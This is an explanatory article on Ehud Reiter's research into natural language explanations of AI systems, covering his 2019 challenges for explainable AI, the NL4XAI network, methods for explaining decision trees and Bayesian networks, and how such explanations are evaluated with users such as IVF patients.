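# Ehud Reiter on natural language explanations of AI systems

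## What does Reiter think an explanation of an AI system should do?

Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist who worked at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland for three decades before retiring in 2026. His field is natural language generation (NLG), the use of computers to produce text from data, a model's output or other text. An NLG program might turn a table of wind speeds into a forecast for an oil rig, or hospital monitor readings into a page for a nurse to read at the start of a shift. From 2019, Reiter applied what he and his colleagues had learned from such programs to explainable AI (XAI), the methods for telling people how or why an AI system produced an output.

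Many XAI methods produce numbers, typically a score for how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. To explain the prediction in English, a person or program has to decide which scores to mention, in what order and in what words. NLG researchers had worked on such decisions for decades before XAI became popular. Reiter argues that the same difficulties recur when putting an AI system's reasoning into words.

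Reiter began teaching and research at Aberdeen in 1995 and co-founded a spin-out company, Arria NLG, in 2010, according to his University of Aberdeen staff profile, *Professor Ehud Reiter*. He was for many years Chief Scientist of Arria, whose software writes financial reports, business summaries and weather forecasts. The university's retirement notice of May 2026, *Ehud Reiter*, highlights two research projects, one that generated updates for parents with a baby in intensive care and one that generated personal stories for children with disabilities to share with teachers and friends. Reiter also wrote two textbooks on NLG, one with Robert Dale in 2000 and one alone in 2025.

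Colleagues marked Reiter's retirement with RetroEval, a symposium in Aberdeen on 1 and 2 June 2026. The organisers invited researchers to review how the testing of NLG systems had changed and what remained unsolved (RetroEval, *Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*, 2026). In *Retirement Plans* (2026), Reiter wrote that the low quality of experiments in AI frustrates him and that he would keep writing about it, while also working on AI that helps patients directly. Both interests appear in his writing on explanations.

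### An explanation from an oil company

In July 2019 Reiter wrote a blog post about XAI. He expanded it into a five-page paper, published in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Interactive Natural Language Technology*, from the workshop held in Tokyo that October. The paper is an argument, with no experiment, about what good explanations look like and why they will be hard for a computer to write.

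In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter starts with a human-written passage from a 1993 Statoil report for a company that was deciding whether to drill an oil well. He picked it at random from many similar ones. The passage assesses whether water or gas lies close to the proposed well. A test produced only minor amounts of water, and neither the water content nor the ratio of gas to oil changed, so the geologists think water or gas very close by is unlikely. However, the pressure data point to barriers about 65 and 250 metres away, and (after some steps that Reiter leaves out) they conclude that a cap of gas could sit above the oil. But gas would start to bubble out of this oil if the pressure fell to 273 bar, and the reservoir is at 327.7 bar. The oil can therefore still absorb more gas, which makes a separate gas cap unlikely.

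The geologists wrote this to help the company decide whether to drill. NLG researchers call what a text should achieve for its reader its communicative goal. A small amount of water would not affect the drilling decision, so Reiter says the explanation is not "wrong" if some turns out to be there. Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the reader will do with it, so anyone testing explanations has to know that purpose first. For AI systems, the purpose might be to help developers debug, to let users catch the system's mistakes (which Reiter calls scrutability), or to build trust.

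The passage is also written for a particular reader, a specialist engineer or geologist, in vocabulary that suits them. Reiter contrasts it with the US government's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which also deals with oil wells but uses very different language because it is written for the general public. He knew the problem of writing for different readers from his own projects, including the Babytalk systems he and colleagues built for neonatal intensive care, which produced very different summaries of the same data for doctors, nurses and parents.

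The passage also has a narrative structure, in Reiter's sense of selected facts with causal or argumentative links between them. The words "however", "therefore" and "on the other hand" mark these links. Without them, the reader would have to weigh a list of measurements alone. The geologists are also open about uncertainty, writing "possibility" and "unlikely" without giving percentages.

The example is only partly useful as a model for XAI. It is a single passage, and Reiter offers no evidence that the company made better decisions because of it. Another important limit is that a geologist who writes "therefore" is reporting a step in the geologists' own reasoning, whereas a program that writes it about a statistical model may be adding a link that is not in the model, because many such models combine evidence from all their inputs at once. Reiter treats this as a research problem.

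Reiter identifies four challenges. The evaluation challenge is to find cheap but reliable ways to estimate whether explanations serve their purpose. The vague language challenge is to use words such as "minor" without misleading anyone. The narrative challenge is to turn a numerical calculation into linked messages, and the data quality challenge is to tell users when weak data have made a prediction less reliable. The summary of his original blog post names only evaluation, narrative and "conceptual alignment", which is roughly the match between the explanation's concepts and the reader's. He seems to have added data quality while writing the longer version.

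### Vague words and unfamiliar features

Reiter argues that people naturally think in qualitative terms, so an explanation will usually be easier to follow if it uses a phrase like "minor amount" where a program would typically print a figure. The danger is that readers may not interpret the phrase as the writer meant it. This danger is small among drilling engineers, who share a sense of how much water is significant. Patients using a risk calculator have no such shared sense, so one might take a "small" chance of cancer to mean one in ten and another one in ten thousand.

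Using exact numbers instead of vague words does not solve this problem. Researchers have paid a lot of attention to communicating risk, but Reiter thinks it is still hard to get people to understand what, say, a 13% risk really means. A program that writes explanations can therefore fail with either vague words or exact numbers. Reiter does not propose an algorithm or model to guide the choice, but he asks for one, particularly one that could detect when a vague word would leave the reader with a worse understanding than before.

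*An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language* (2017), by Alonso, Ramos-Soto, Reiter and van Deemter, reports an evaluation of explanations of an AI system that classified leaves. The classifier was a fuzzy rule-based system, which applies if-then rules to graded categories instead of sharp cut-offs, so a leaf can count as somewhat long. An expert wrote the textual interpretation by hand, following the method in Reiter and Dale's textbook, and a web survey supported the study's hypothesis.

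Reiter recalls that a professor of ecology at Aberdeen struggled to understand some of the explanations the team showed him, because they used features he did not normally use to classify leaves. This single anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is telling because the professor was an expert on the subject. More fluent sentences would not have helped him, because the obstacle was the features, which the people who build a model generally choose before anyone writes an explanation.

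Reiter suggests giving priority to messages about features and concepts the user already knows, and choosing terms that make sense to that user. He makes an exception for debugging, where the reader is the engineer who built the model and knows its features well. For everyone else, the advice is sound as long as the model relies on some familiar features. If it relies mostly on unfamiliar ones, the writer has to choose between an explanation the user can follow and one that mentions the features that determined the model's output. Reiter does not say in the 2019 paper which the writer should choose.

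### Data quality and the patient in Delhi

Reiter thinks researchers have paid less attention to data quality than to risk. His main example is a model for predicting lung cancer that is trained only on data from Americans, then used for a resident of Delhi who has been malnourished for most of her life. Few Americans grow up malnourished or in extremely polluted surroundings, so the model has had little chance to learn how either affects cancer risk, but it will still return a number for her. Reiter wants any explanation in such a case to highlight the bias in the training data and anything else that reduces accuracy.

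The case is hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how large the error would be, but the warning he asks for is probably the most demanding request in the paper. If the inputs are things like age, smoking and family history, the model's arithmetic is the same for this woman as for an American who gave the same answers, so an accurate account of it would not show why her result is doubtful. To write the warning, an NLG system would need information from outside the model: who was in the training data, how this patient differs from them, and whether the difference matters for lung cancer, which is a medical question.

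Missing inputs cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Reiter imagines an adopted man who has no contact with his birth parents and so does not know whether lung cancer runs in his family. Many AI models can still produce an answer without this information, which is convenient but can hide a loss of accuracy from the man who has to act on the answer. The program can detect that a field is blank, so a warning should be much easier to produce than in the Delhi case.

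Both requests follow from the idea that an explanation has a communicative goal. If the text is meant to help someone decide, a reader who does not know that the estimate is unreliable may decide badly, however clear the rest of the text is. Reiter found little earlier NLG research to build on. He cites one exception, a 2017 paper on summarising incomplete data that he wrote with Stephanie Inglis and Somayajulu Sripada.

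### NL4XAI

By the time the paper came out, Reiter was part of NL4XAI ("Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence"), a European project to train PhD students on these problems. In *The NL4XAI program*, a retrospective from 2026, Alonso-Moral traces the idea to 2016, when he was a visiting researcher in Aberdeen under Reiter and Kees van Deemter. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just published its challenge on explainable AI. Alonso-Moral went to a talk in Aberdeen about the EU's Marie Curie training networks and began to plan one. He recalls Reiter telling him that people prefer to explain things in language, with visualisation as a complement, and this became the network's motto. At an NLG conference in 2018 he discussed a draft with Reiter, van Deemter, Albert Gatt, Claire Gardent and Mariët Theune, who all joined the proposal. The EU approved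 it in 2019.

The grant was €2,843,888, according to *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a page of copied EU open data on the website Opendata, web and dolomites. Aberdeen's share was €303,172, the largest after that of the coordinator, the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The project was due to run from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2023, but the network scheduled its final conference for 24 May 2024 at the University of Twente, according to the University of Malta's *NL4XAI comes to an end* (2024).

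*Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Alonso, Barro and colleagues, 2021), a position paper that Reiter co-wrote, describes eleven doctoral projects in four strands. Four projects are on models that people can understand, two on language technology, two on argumentation (how to organise an explanation as arguments or as a dialogue) and three on interactive interfaces such as virtual characters. The paper repeats two of Reiter's four challenges, evaluation and data quality, almost word for word as problems for all eleven researchers. Of the other two, narrative became the general aim, and vague language was replaced by a much broader question about how the effectiveness of an explanation depends on the domain, the user, the level of precision and the form of the text.

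Reiter was the main supervisor of one project and second supervisor of another, both in the strand on models. The Aberdeen project concerned Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with probability tables, used to update beliefs when evidence arrives. Reiter (2019), in *PhD in Explaining Bayesian Reasoning*, advertised for someone to present such reasoning as arguments and counter-arguments or as a story, adapt it to users' expertise, communicate uncertainty and data quality, and find out whether the explanations were useful. These aims are much like those in the workshop paper. Jaime Sevilla took the post, and Adarsa Sivaprasad later replaced him and worked with Reiter on how to express uncertainty to patients. The other project was in Santiago under Alberto Bugarín. Conor Hennessy started it, and Nikolay Babakov took over and finished a thesis in 2025 on how to construct Bayesian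 networks and explain them in words.

Reiter also taught the network's students how to test their work. In *NLG Evaluation*, the slides for a 2022 talk, he told them that the best tests measure how a text helps the people who use it, though such tests are difficult. He also told them not to use BLEU, a popular score that software computes by comparing a text with human-written ones. For explanations, he said, researchers poorly understood how to measure scrutability or trust. His advice seems to have had some effect, since Alonso-Moral reports that most of the students ran user studies, although some also proposed new automatic metrics.

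Reiter counts 58 publications from the network: 36 conference papers, 11 journal articles, 4 book chapters and 7 doctoral dissertations. Its members also released 9 datasets. The pandemic, new requirements after Brexit and a series of resignations made the work harder than planned. Five of the eleven projects, including both of Reiter's, needed a second researcher after the first left. Three more dissertations were due in 2026, including Sivaprasad's, and one Warsaw project, on argumentation, will not produce a published thesis.

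Alonso-Moral also writes that Reiter played a central role. He conceived the network and was writing for a symposium in Reiter's honour, so he is likely to be generous, but the origin of the idea, the two projects and the teaching all support his view. The publication count is weaker evidence that anyone now gets better explanations. CORDIS, the EU's project database, still lists the original promise to put the main results into a common open-source software framework accessible to all European citizens. Alonso-Moral reports that the network's outcomes are openly available online but does not mention a common framework.

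## How can a model's reasoning be turned into text?

In a 2019 paper, Reiter asked for ways to turn a numerical calculation into a narrative but did not supply one. He later helped develop two methods, one for decision trees and one for Bayesian networks. The tests in a decision tree and the probability tables in a Bayesian network are open to inspection, so the program that writes the explanation has full access to how the model reached its answer. The hard part is deciding how much of that to tell the reader, and in what order.

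### A surprising nursery place

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a sequence of tests to the input features. The usual explanation of a prediction lists the tests that decided the case, followed by the outcome. In *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on such explanations. Reiter co-wrote the paper with three others, including Ingrid Zukerman of Monash University in Australia, who had worked since the 1990s on programs that anticipate what a reader will infer from a text.

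One of their trees has 47 nodes and predicts the outcome of a child's nursery application. It was correct on 93% of the test data. For a child whose parents have challenging jobs, who already has good childcare and whose health is average, the tree predicts priority acceptance. A plain explanation would list those three facts and add that such children are almost certain to get priority. This is correct, but it would probably puzzle anyone who knows the nursery, because children with good childcare do not usually get priority.

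The new explanation starts from that puzzle by noting that, from the data, one might expect children with good childcare to be "a great deal more likely" to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%). But according to the explanation, the AI system has learned that among children with average health and parents in challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority (close to 100%). Both figures can be true because the 11% covers all children with good childcare, and this child belongs to a small group within them.

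The program finds such conflicts by comparing two probabilities for each outcome. The prior probability is the outcome's share among all applicants, which is 32% for priority and 34% for the waiting list. The posterior probability is its share among applicants with one particular feature value, in this case good childcare. Among these applicants, priority is less common than it is overall (11% against 32%), and the waiting list is more common (54% against 34%) and is the most common outcome. The program therefore treats the waiting list as the outcome a reader could plausibly expect. The tree predicts a different outcome, so there is a conflict to explain.

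The program also looks for features that should have mattered but did not. Children whose parents have challenging jobs get priority more often than applicants overall (46% against 32%), yet for some children the tree never tests the parents' employment. In those cases, the program states that employment has no effect on the outcome in this situation before describing the path through the tree. If several features cause the same type of conflict, the program picks the one with the strongest contrast and ignores the rest.

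The nursery text still falls short of Reiter's own advice on familiar concepts. It describes the child's health only as "average", which in this dataset can mean that the child has a mental or physical disorder that affects admission. A reader who knew this would find the priority place much less surprising.

### From percentages to phrases

The phrase "a great deal more likely" comes from an older experiment. In *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (first presented at a conference in 1989), Elsaesser and Henrion (2013) asked staff at the MITRE Corporation to choose phrases for changes in probability. Nineteen people gave usable answers, covering 747 pairs of probabilities. Their choices followed the gap in percentage points more closely than the ratio of the probabilities or of the odds. People typically used "a little more likely" for gaps under about 9 points, "somewhat more"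 up to about 18, "quite a bit more" up to about 32, and "a great deal more" beyond that. Cut-offs fitted to these answers matched people's choices 72% of the time.

Maruf and colleagues merged the two middle phrases into "more likely" after a small pilot study. The gap between 54% and 11% is 43 points, well within the range for "a great deal more". They also print the percentages in brackets. This is a sensible answer to Reiter's worry about vague language, because a reader who interprets the phrase differently can check the number.

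A rule based only on the difference between two probabilities works less well for rare events. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as "a little more likely", as does a rise from 50% to 54%, even though the first makes the event five times as likely. The original experiment used an abstract "Event A" to avoid effects of context, so it did not test how people would describe the same rise in their own risk of cancer.

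### The 2021 study

Maruf and colleagues tested the explanations on 83 people, after discarding 26 unreliable responses. Of the 83 participants, 41 played the director of a nursery and 42 played a sales representative at a telecoms company, where a second tree predicted which customers would leave. For each case, participants saw the features and the relevant probabilities, guessed the outcome, and then learned what the tree had predicted. They saw a plain explanation and a conflict-based one side by side, rated each from 1 to 5, and said which they preferred.

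In the nursery study, the new explanations scored higher on helping people understand the AI's reasoning (3.61 against 3.02), completeness (3.43 against 3.00) and willingness to act on the prediction (3.56 against 3.23). They scored slightly worse on misleading, contradictory or irrelevant information (2.72 against 2.55, where lower is better). In the telecoms study, only the difference in completeness was statistically significant. Participants preferred the new explanation to the plain one in 112 nursery comparisons and the plain one in 45. In the telecoms study, they preferred the new one in 117 comparisons and the plain one in 78. In the remaining comparisons, they chose both or neither.

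The preferences depended on the type of conflict:

| What might surprise the reader | Nursery: new vs plain | Telecoms: new vs plain |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome looked unlikely | 33 vs 12 | 46 vs 21 |
| A different outcome looked most likely | 33 vs 13 | 23 vs 6 |
| A different outcome looked most likely, and the feature behind that expectation had no effect | 38 vs 14 | 34 vs 31 |
| The outcome was as expected, but the feature behind that expectation had no effect | 8 vs 6 | 14 vs 20 |

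People seem to want help understanding a surprising outcome much more than a feature that turned out not to matter. Telecoms participants also favoured the new explanation more strongly when they had guessed the prediction wrong or could not decide. In those cases they chose it over the plain one by 39 to 6, compared with 78 to 72 when they had guessed correctly.

This is good evidence that an explanation should deal with the reader's surprise, but the study made that surprise easy to predict because participants had just seen the probabilities that the program uses to work out what they might expect. A real nursery director would have expectations from experience, which the program cannot see, and the paper does not claim to address those. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), by other researchers, studies software agents that act on beliefs and goals. It also stresses that the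 alternative in an explanation should match what the user expected, and suggests letting the user name it.

Another problem is that the new explanations were longer, averaging 60 words compared with 29 for the plain ones, so some of the preference may be for more text. Length doesn't explain all of it, because two of the longer types did no better than plain ones in the telecoms study. The program also found at least one conflict for 78% of the nursery test cases and for every telecoms test case. A daily user would therefore get the long version nearly every time, even when the prediction was unsurprising.

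### Letting the reader ask

When a system doesn't know what people expect from an explanation, it can let them ask for what they want. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, reported the first study again and added a second, with 89 participants, nearly all in North America. In the second study, the decision tree predicted whether someone was at high or low risk of coronary heart disease. Participants pretended to be three patients in turn. For each patient, they received a plain explanation and the goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction. They then chose at least three of six follow-up questions.

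One patient was a man of 57 with high total cholesterol and borderline HDL cholesterol, whom the tree put at high risk. The program answers "why not low risk?" by following his path through the tree and finding the test at which the probability of low risk falls most. About 60% of men aged 43 to 60 with borderline HDL cholesterol are at low risk, but the figure falls to zero for those who also have high total cholesterol, so the program gives his high total cholesterol as the reason. It answers "what would change the prediction?" by searching for paths that end in low risk without changing his age or sex. Either a lower total cholesterol or an optimal HDL level would change his prediction to low risk.

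The question about what would change the prediction ranked first when people's goal was to understand or change the prediction, and second when their goal was to keep it. Among people who wanted to change the prediction, the answer to this question scored 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for the plain explanation. Ratings of the different explanations were mostly similar for the other two goals. Together with the 2021 results, these findings support contrastive explanations, which tell the reader why the model gave one outcome and not another, or what would lead to the other. However, the study paired each goal with only one patient, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the patient's details.

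Answers about changing a prediction can also mislead. If the same man asks about starting to smoke, the program replies that smoking "has no effect on the prediction" given his other values. This is true of the tree, which already puts him at high risk, but a patient could easily read it as medical reassurance.

Neither study told participants how reliable the tree was for the individual case, although Reiter had asked for such warnings in 2019. Zukerman and Maruf studied how to communicate this uncertainty, without Reiter, in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (2024), and found that people preferred frequencies to statements such as "the AI is 90% confident". The tree method is also limited to one feature at a time, and it cannot shorten a long path, which matters little for trees of around 40 nodes but would matter for larger ones.

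### Following evidence through a Bayesian network

Evidence in a Bayesian network can travel through the graph from causes to effects or from effects to causes, often by several routes at once, so there is no single path to describe. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020) noted that earlier attempts to explain these networks had relied largely on graphics. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) presented a method from the NL4XAI project that explains the routes in words.

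Their main example is a small network about lung disease that other researchers made up in the 1980s for demonstrations. Smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, travel affects the chance of tuberculosis, and either cancer or tuberculosis can produce an abnormal X-ray. An abnormal X-ray makes it more likely that a patient has cancer or tuberculosis, so if the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes more likely.

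That chain, called a factor argument, is a possibly branching route along which evidence travels from the observations to the target, the variable the user wants to know about. At each step the program multiplies the relevant probability table by the incoming evidence and sums over the variables it no longer needs. It then divides by what the table would have given without the evidence, leaving only the change. The result at the end of the route is the argument's effect, which measures how far the evidence shifts the odds between the target's possible values.

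The argument's strength is the logarithm of that shift. In an earlier paper on the method, *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) calculated that the X-ray argument favours lung cancer by 0.9515 to 0.0485, or nearly 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.98. If a target has more than two values, the program compares the value of interest with the average of the others.

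The 2024 method turns each change in log-odds into a word. The last column below converts the cut-offs back into ordinary odds:

| Word | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Tenuously | below 0.1 | less than 1.1 |
| Weakly | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Moderately | 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Strongly | 1 to 10 | 2.7 to 22,000 |
| Certainly | above 10 | more than 22,000 |

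"Strongly" therefore covers both evidence that triples the odds and evidence that multiplies them by ten thousand. The paper cites no experiment on how readers understand these words. The words also describe how much the evidence changes the odds, not the final probability. If a patient's chance of lung cancer was 5% beforehand, the X-ray argument would raise it to about 51%, so cancer would be "strongly more likely" but only about as likely as not. The scale is also inconsistent with the one for trees. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, which counts as "strongly" more likely on this scale but only "a little more likely" on the one for trees.

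The program puts these words into templates. It uses "causes" when the evidence runs from cause to effect in the graph, and "is evidence that" when it runs from effect to cause. A contrastive version first gives what would usually follow from a lung disease, then adds that the absence of tuberculosis makes cancer more certain. Another version is a one-sentence overview that leaves out the steps.

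### Evidence that belongs together

The program must also decide whether to present two pieces of evidence separately or as one argument. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which A and B are each true half the time and C is true exactly when both are. The probability of C starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that either A or B is true raises it to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 3. A reader who saw two separate arguments would reasonably combine them into a factor of 9, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. But if A and B are both true, C is certain. The program has to present them together, because the separate arguments leave out how A and B interact.

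In general, the program finds every simple route from the observations to the target and tries combinations of them. For each one, it compares the routes' joint effect with the product of their separate effects. If the two are close enough, it keeps the routes as separate arguments, since shorter arguments are easier to read; otherwise it joins them. It then sorts the arguments by strength and typically shows only the top few.

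Methods such as SHAP score how much each input matters, but they do not directly show which lines of reasoning connect an input to the conclusion. Sevilla points out that SHAP might show that bronchitis matters for shortness of breath, but it would not directly show whether the direct link matters more than the indirect one, in which bronchitis suggests smoking, smoking suggests cancer, and cancer causes shortness of breath.

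The program can need a lot of computing time, because the number of routes can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and the number of combinations grows faster still. Even when it combines at most two routes, the program suits networks of around 20 variables. It also handles only variables with separate categories, so a continuous measurement such as blood pressure would first have to be converted to "low", "normal" or "high".

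### How well the arguments match the network

The formula for each step is a heuristic with no clear meaning in probability theory, so Sevilla and colleagues checked whether the arguments, taken together, give the same answers as the network. They ran 200 trials on each of seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with random observations and targets. They compared the results with those of message passing, a standard algorithm in which neighbouring parts of the network repeatedly update each other.

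The average error in probability was between 0.07 and 0.14, depending on the network. An error of 0.14 could turn a 50% chance into 64%, which is too large an error for a patient deciding whether to have an operation. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the arguments nearly always ranked more likely outcomes above less likely ones, but they tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. These results support using the arguments to show which evidence mattered and in which direction, and taking the probabilities from the network.

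In Sevilla's earlier test on the lung-disease network, the arguments had an average error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for ignoring the evidence. The median errors were much closer, at 5.0 and 5.5 points, which suggests that the arguments help most when the evidence changes the probability a lot.

### The lung-disease user study

Sevilla and colleagues then compared three explanations of the lung-disease network. A baseline stated only how the evidence changed a probability, for example that an abnormal X-ray and no shortness of breath raised the probability of not having bronchitis from 55.0% to 80.7%. An existing method by other researchers sorted the important evidence into what supported the change and what did not. The new method set out the factor arguments. All three came with pictures of the network.

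The team recruited 25 people from their professional network in computing and engineering and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Participants gave the factor arguments 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand how and why the probabilities changed, compared with 3.24 for the baseline and 3.15 for the existing method. The factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline (3.83 against 3.63). When participants chose the explanation that had helped them most, the factor arguments received 27 votes, the baseline 9 and the existing method 5.

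The lead is large, but the sample is small, and each person judged two scenarios, so the 41 votes are not independent. The paper presents this as an evaluation in the medical domain, but the study did not recruit doctors or patients, and the network is a teaching example. Some participants found the new explanations too detailed. When asked which methods they would combine, participants most often chose the factor arguments with the baseline (19 of 36 votes). A short statement of what changed, with the reasoning underneath for those who want it, would probably work better than either alone.

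In a later paper, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín showed a wider group of 124 people from varied backgrounds predictions with and without explanations that describe the most meaningful routes separately. The explanations significantly improved participants' ratings of their understanding and trust, although participants had often considered the predictions justified before seeing any explanation.

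## How should explanations be tested, and what do users ask?

In the studies of decision trees and Bayesian networks, participants mostly rated explanations for qualities such as clarity and completeness. For Reiter, whether high ratings make an explanation good depends on its purpose. In 2019 he listed debugging, scrutability and trust as common purposes, but said the list was far from complete. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and fail badly at another.

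### Debugging, scrutability and trust

Suppose a hospital program recommends a drug dose based on the patient's weight. It uses the latest weight in her record, 82 kg, but that was entered fourteen months ago and she has since lost 25 kg. The program explains that the standard dose is suitable because her kidneys work normally and she has no history of bleeding. Both facts are true and support the dose, so a doctor who reads them will probably trust the recommendation more. But the dose is too high, and nothing in the explanation would help the doctor notice.

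If the explanation gave the weight and its date, the doctor, who can see how thin the patient is, could catch the mistake. Reiter thinks scrutability is especially important when the user has information the system lacks. His own example is a medical system that has the patient's record but cannot observe the patient. In this case, the more scrutable explanation would rightly lower the doctor's trust. An engineer debugging the program would instead need an explanation showing that the program always uses the latest weight on file, however old.

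Trust still matters because doctors and engineers who accept an AI recommendation are liable if something goes wrong, so Reiter expects them not to use systems they distrust. But if a study measures only whether trust went up, the misleading explanation above would count as a success. This danger seems to be real. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with various kinds of AI advice. Adding an explanation might do more harm than good in some situations, perhaps because people find the mere presence of one too persuasive.

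Researchers could test scrutability directly by planting mistakes in some recommendations and counting how many users catch them with and without the explanation. The same experiment could test trust properly, since a good explanation should make people rely more on correct recommendations and less on wrong ones.

### Decisions, ratings and scores

Planting mistakes would be a form of extrinsic evaluation, which tests a text by its effect on what people do. Reiter put it first in his 2022 talk to the NL4XAI students. In one of his examples, doctors listened to consultations and then corrected notes drafted by software. The corrections took 136 seconds per note, which is a long time for a ten-minute consultation but less than writing the note by hand would take. A clinic could use that figure directly when deciding whether to adopt the software. For explanations, Reiter had earlier pointed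 to a study by Biran and McKeown that tested whether explanations improved people's financial decisions.

Intrinsic evaluation, which asks people to rate or assess a text, is easier. Reiter and colleagues used it for BT-Nurse, the Babytalk system for nurses. In 165 trials with 54 nurses, the nurses rated 90% of the texts understandable, 70% accurate and 60% helpful. The study had no comparison text and did not measure whether the babies did better. The choice of question matters, because a survey only about clarity would have made the system look much better than one about accuracy. Reiter considers intrinsic evaluation sensible in many cases if researchers design it well.

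Reiter ranks automatic metrics last and thinks they should never be the main evidence. He and Anja Belz tested several metrics on computer-written weather forecasts for oil rigs. They asked people in the industry to assess forecasts from several systems, then scored the same systems with BLEU and similar metrics. The system that people liked best ranked only fourth on BLEU.

One pair of forecasts from the talk suggests how this can happen. The human forecaster wrote that the wind would become variable at "10 or less by midnight", and the program wrote "4-8 by late evening". A reader might be happy with either, but a metric that compares words counts each difference against the program. Explanations have the same problem because there are usually many good ways to explain a prediction. Small differences in wording can also be serious. Changing "no" to "an" in "Smoking has no effect on this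 prediction" reverses its meaning.

Researchers can also use another cheap option, asking one large language model (LLM) to judge another's text. In a 2026 paper, Reiter wrote that this seems to work well in some cases but not in others, and that many researchers do not check whether it works in theirs. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek reached a similar view in the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026), after a keyword analysis of 24,291 papers. They found that the use of human evaluation had held steady over the past decade, but that a substantial share of papers used LLM judges without any human check.

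The cheapest method that still involves users is to ask them how scrutable or trustworthy an explanation is. In 2019 Reiter asked whether their answers are reliable, and whether researchers should check the explanations for accuracy first. The question was still open in his 2022 talk. Self-reports seem particularly weak for scrutability, because a reader who has missed a mistake does not know that the explanation failed to reveal it. The doctor in the dosing example might well give the misleading explanation the highest rating.

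### What IVF patients asked

Researchers who use any of these tests assume they already know what users want explained. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, checked this assumption with people who had used or might use OPIS, a public website that estimates the chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Users enter details such as the woman's age, any previous pregnancy, how long she has been trying to conceive and known causes of infertility. The website shows a graph of the chance of a live birth over six cycles of treatment, with some text to explain it.

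The model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its developers fitted it to records of 113,873 women who had IVF in the UK between 1999 and 2008. Its C index is 0.73, which means roughly that if one woman had a baby and another did not, the model would assign the first woman a higher probability 73% of the time.

The team first analysed 62 feedback responses that users left between May 2020 and October 2024, 48 from patients and 14 from healthcare professionals. All the professionals said they could understand the results, but 22% of patients reported difficulty. After removing irrelevant remarks, the team had 31 written comments from 22 patients. Some were about the display on mobile phones, and others were about the word "cycle". The website defines the word, but many users overlooked the definition or found it unclear.

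Apart from problems with the interface, patients most often asked why the tool ignored something they thought important. One had severe endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, and assumed her real chance was lower than the website's figure. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live births, which the website doesn't mention. Another user, in a lesbian relationship, pointed out that the question about time spent trying to conceive made no sense for her.

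To sort the comments, the team started from a published bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. Other researchers had compiled it from interviews with 20 user experience designers. It had no category for questions about missing features, so the team added one and proposed four possible answers. They have different implications for the patient:

| Why the model does not use the feature | How far the patient can rely on the prediction |
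|---|---|
| The developers considered it, and it had no impact in their data | Probably as far as before |
| Earlier research had shown that it was not an important predictor | Probably as far as before |
| It matters, but the training data contained too few cases like hers | Less, because the prediction may be wrong for her |
| The developers did not consider it, for example because nobody yet knew its effect | Unclear until someone studies it |

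These answers have to come from what the developers knew and decided, not from the model's calculations. The same is true of the warning Reiter wanted for the patient in Delhi. The decision-tree program can report that an input had no effect on a prediction, but only if the tree could have used that input.

Even the reassuring answers need careful wording, because a condition that makes no significant difference across a large group could still matter for the few patients with its most severe form. It would be accurate to say "We checked endometriosis and it did not improve our predictions overall", but "endometriosis does not affect your chances" would go well beyond the evidence.

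Reiter's (2025) blog post about the study, *Patients want to know what information an AI model considers*, replaces the last answer in the table with a broader one, that the world has changed since the developers built the model. Treatments improve, and more same-sex couples may seek IVF. This is a real concern for a model fitted to data that end in 2008, although researchers have since validated the model on patients treated up to 2016.

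### Feeling informed

The team then ran an online survey of 13 people recruited through UK fertility support groups, and excluded two who had no experience of IVF. The remaining 11 were not typical patients, since all had university degrees, eight of them at master's or doctoral level. Participants looked at the prediction for a fictional patient called Anna, said whether they understood it, and answered three questions about the graph, such as her chance of success after six cycles. They also rated their trust in the tool.

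On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their own understanding at 0.86 on average and scored an average of 0.76 on the questions. The correlation between the two was −0.4, so people who felt they understood more tended to score slightly worse. The correlation between trust and how well people felt they understood was 0.75.

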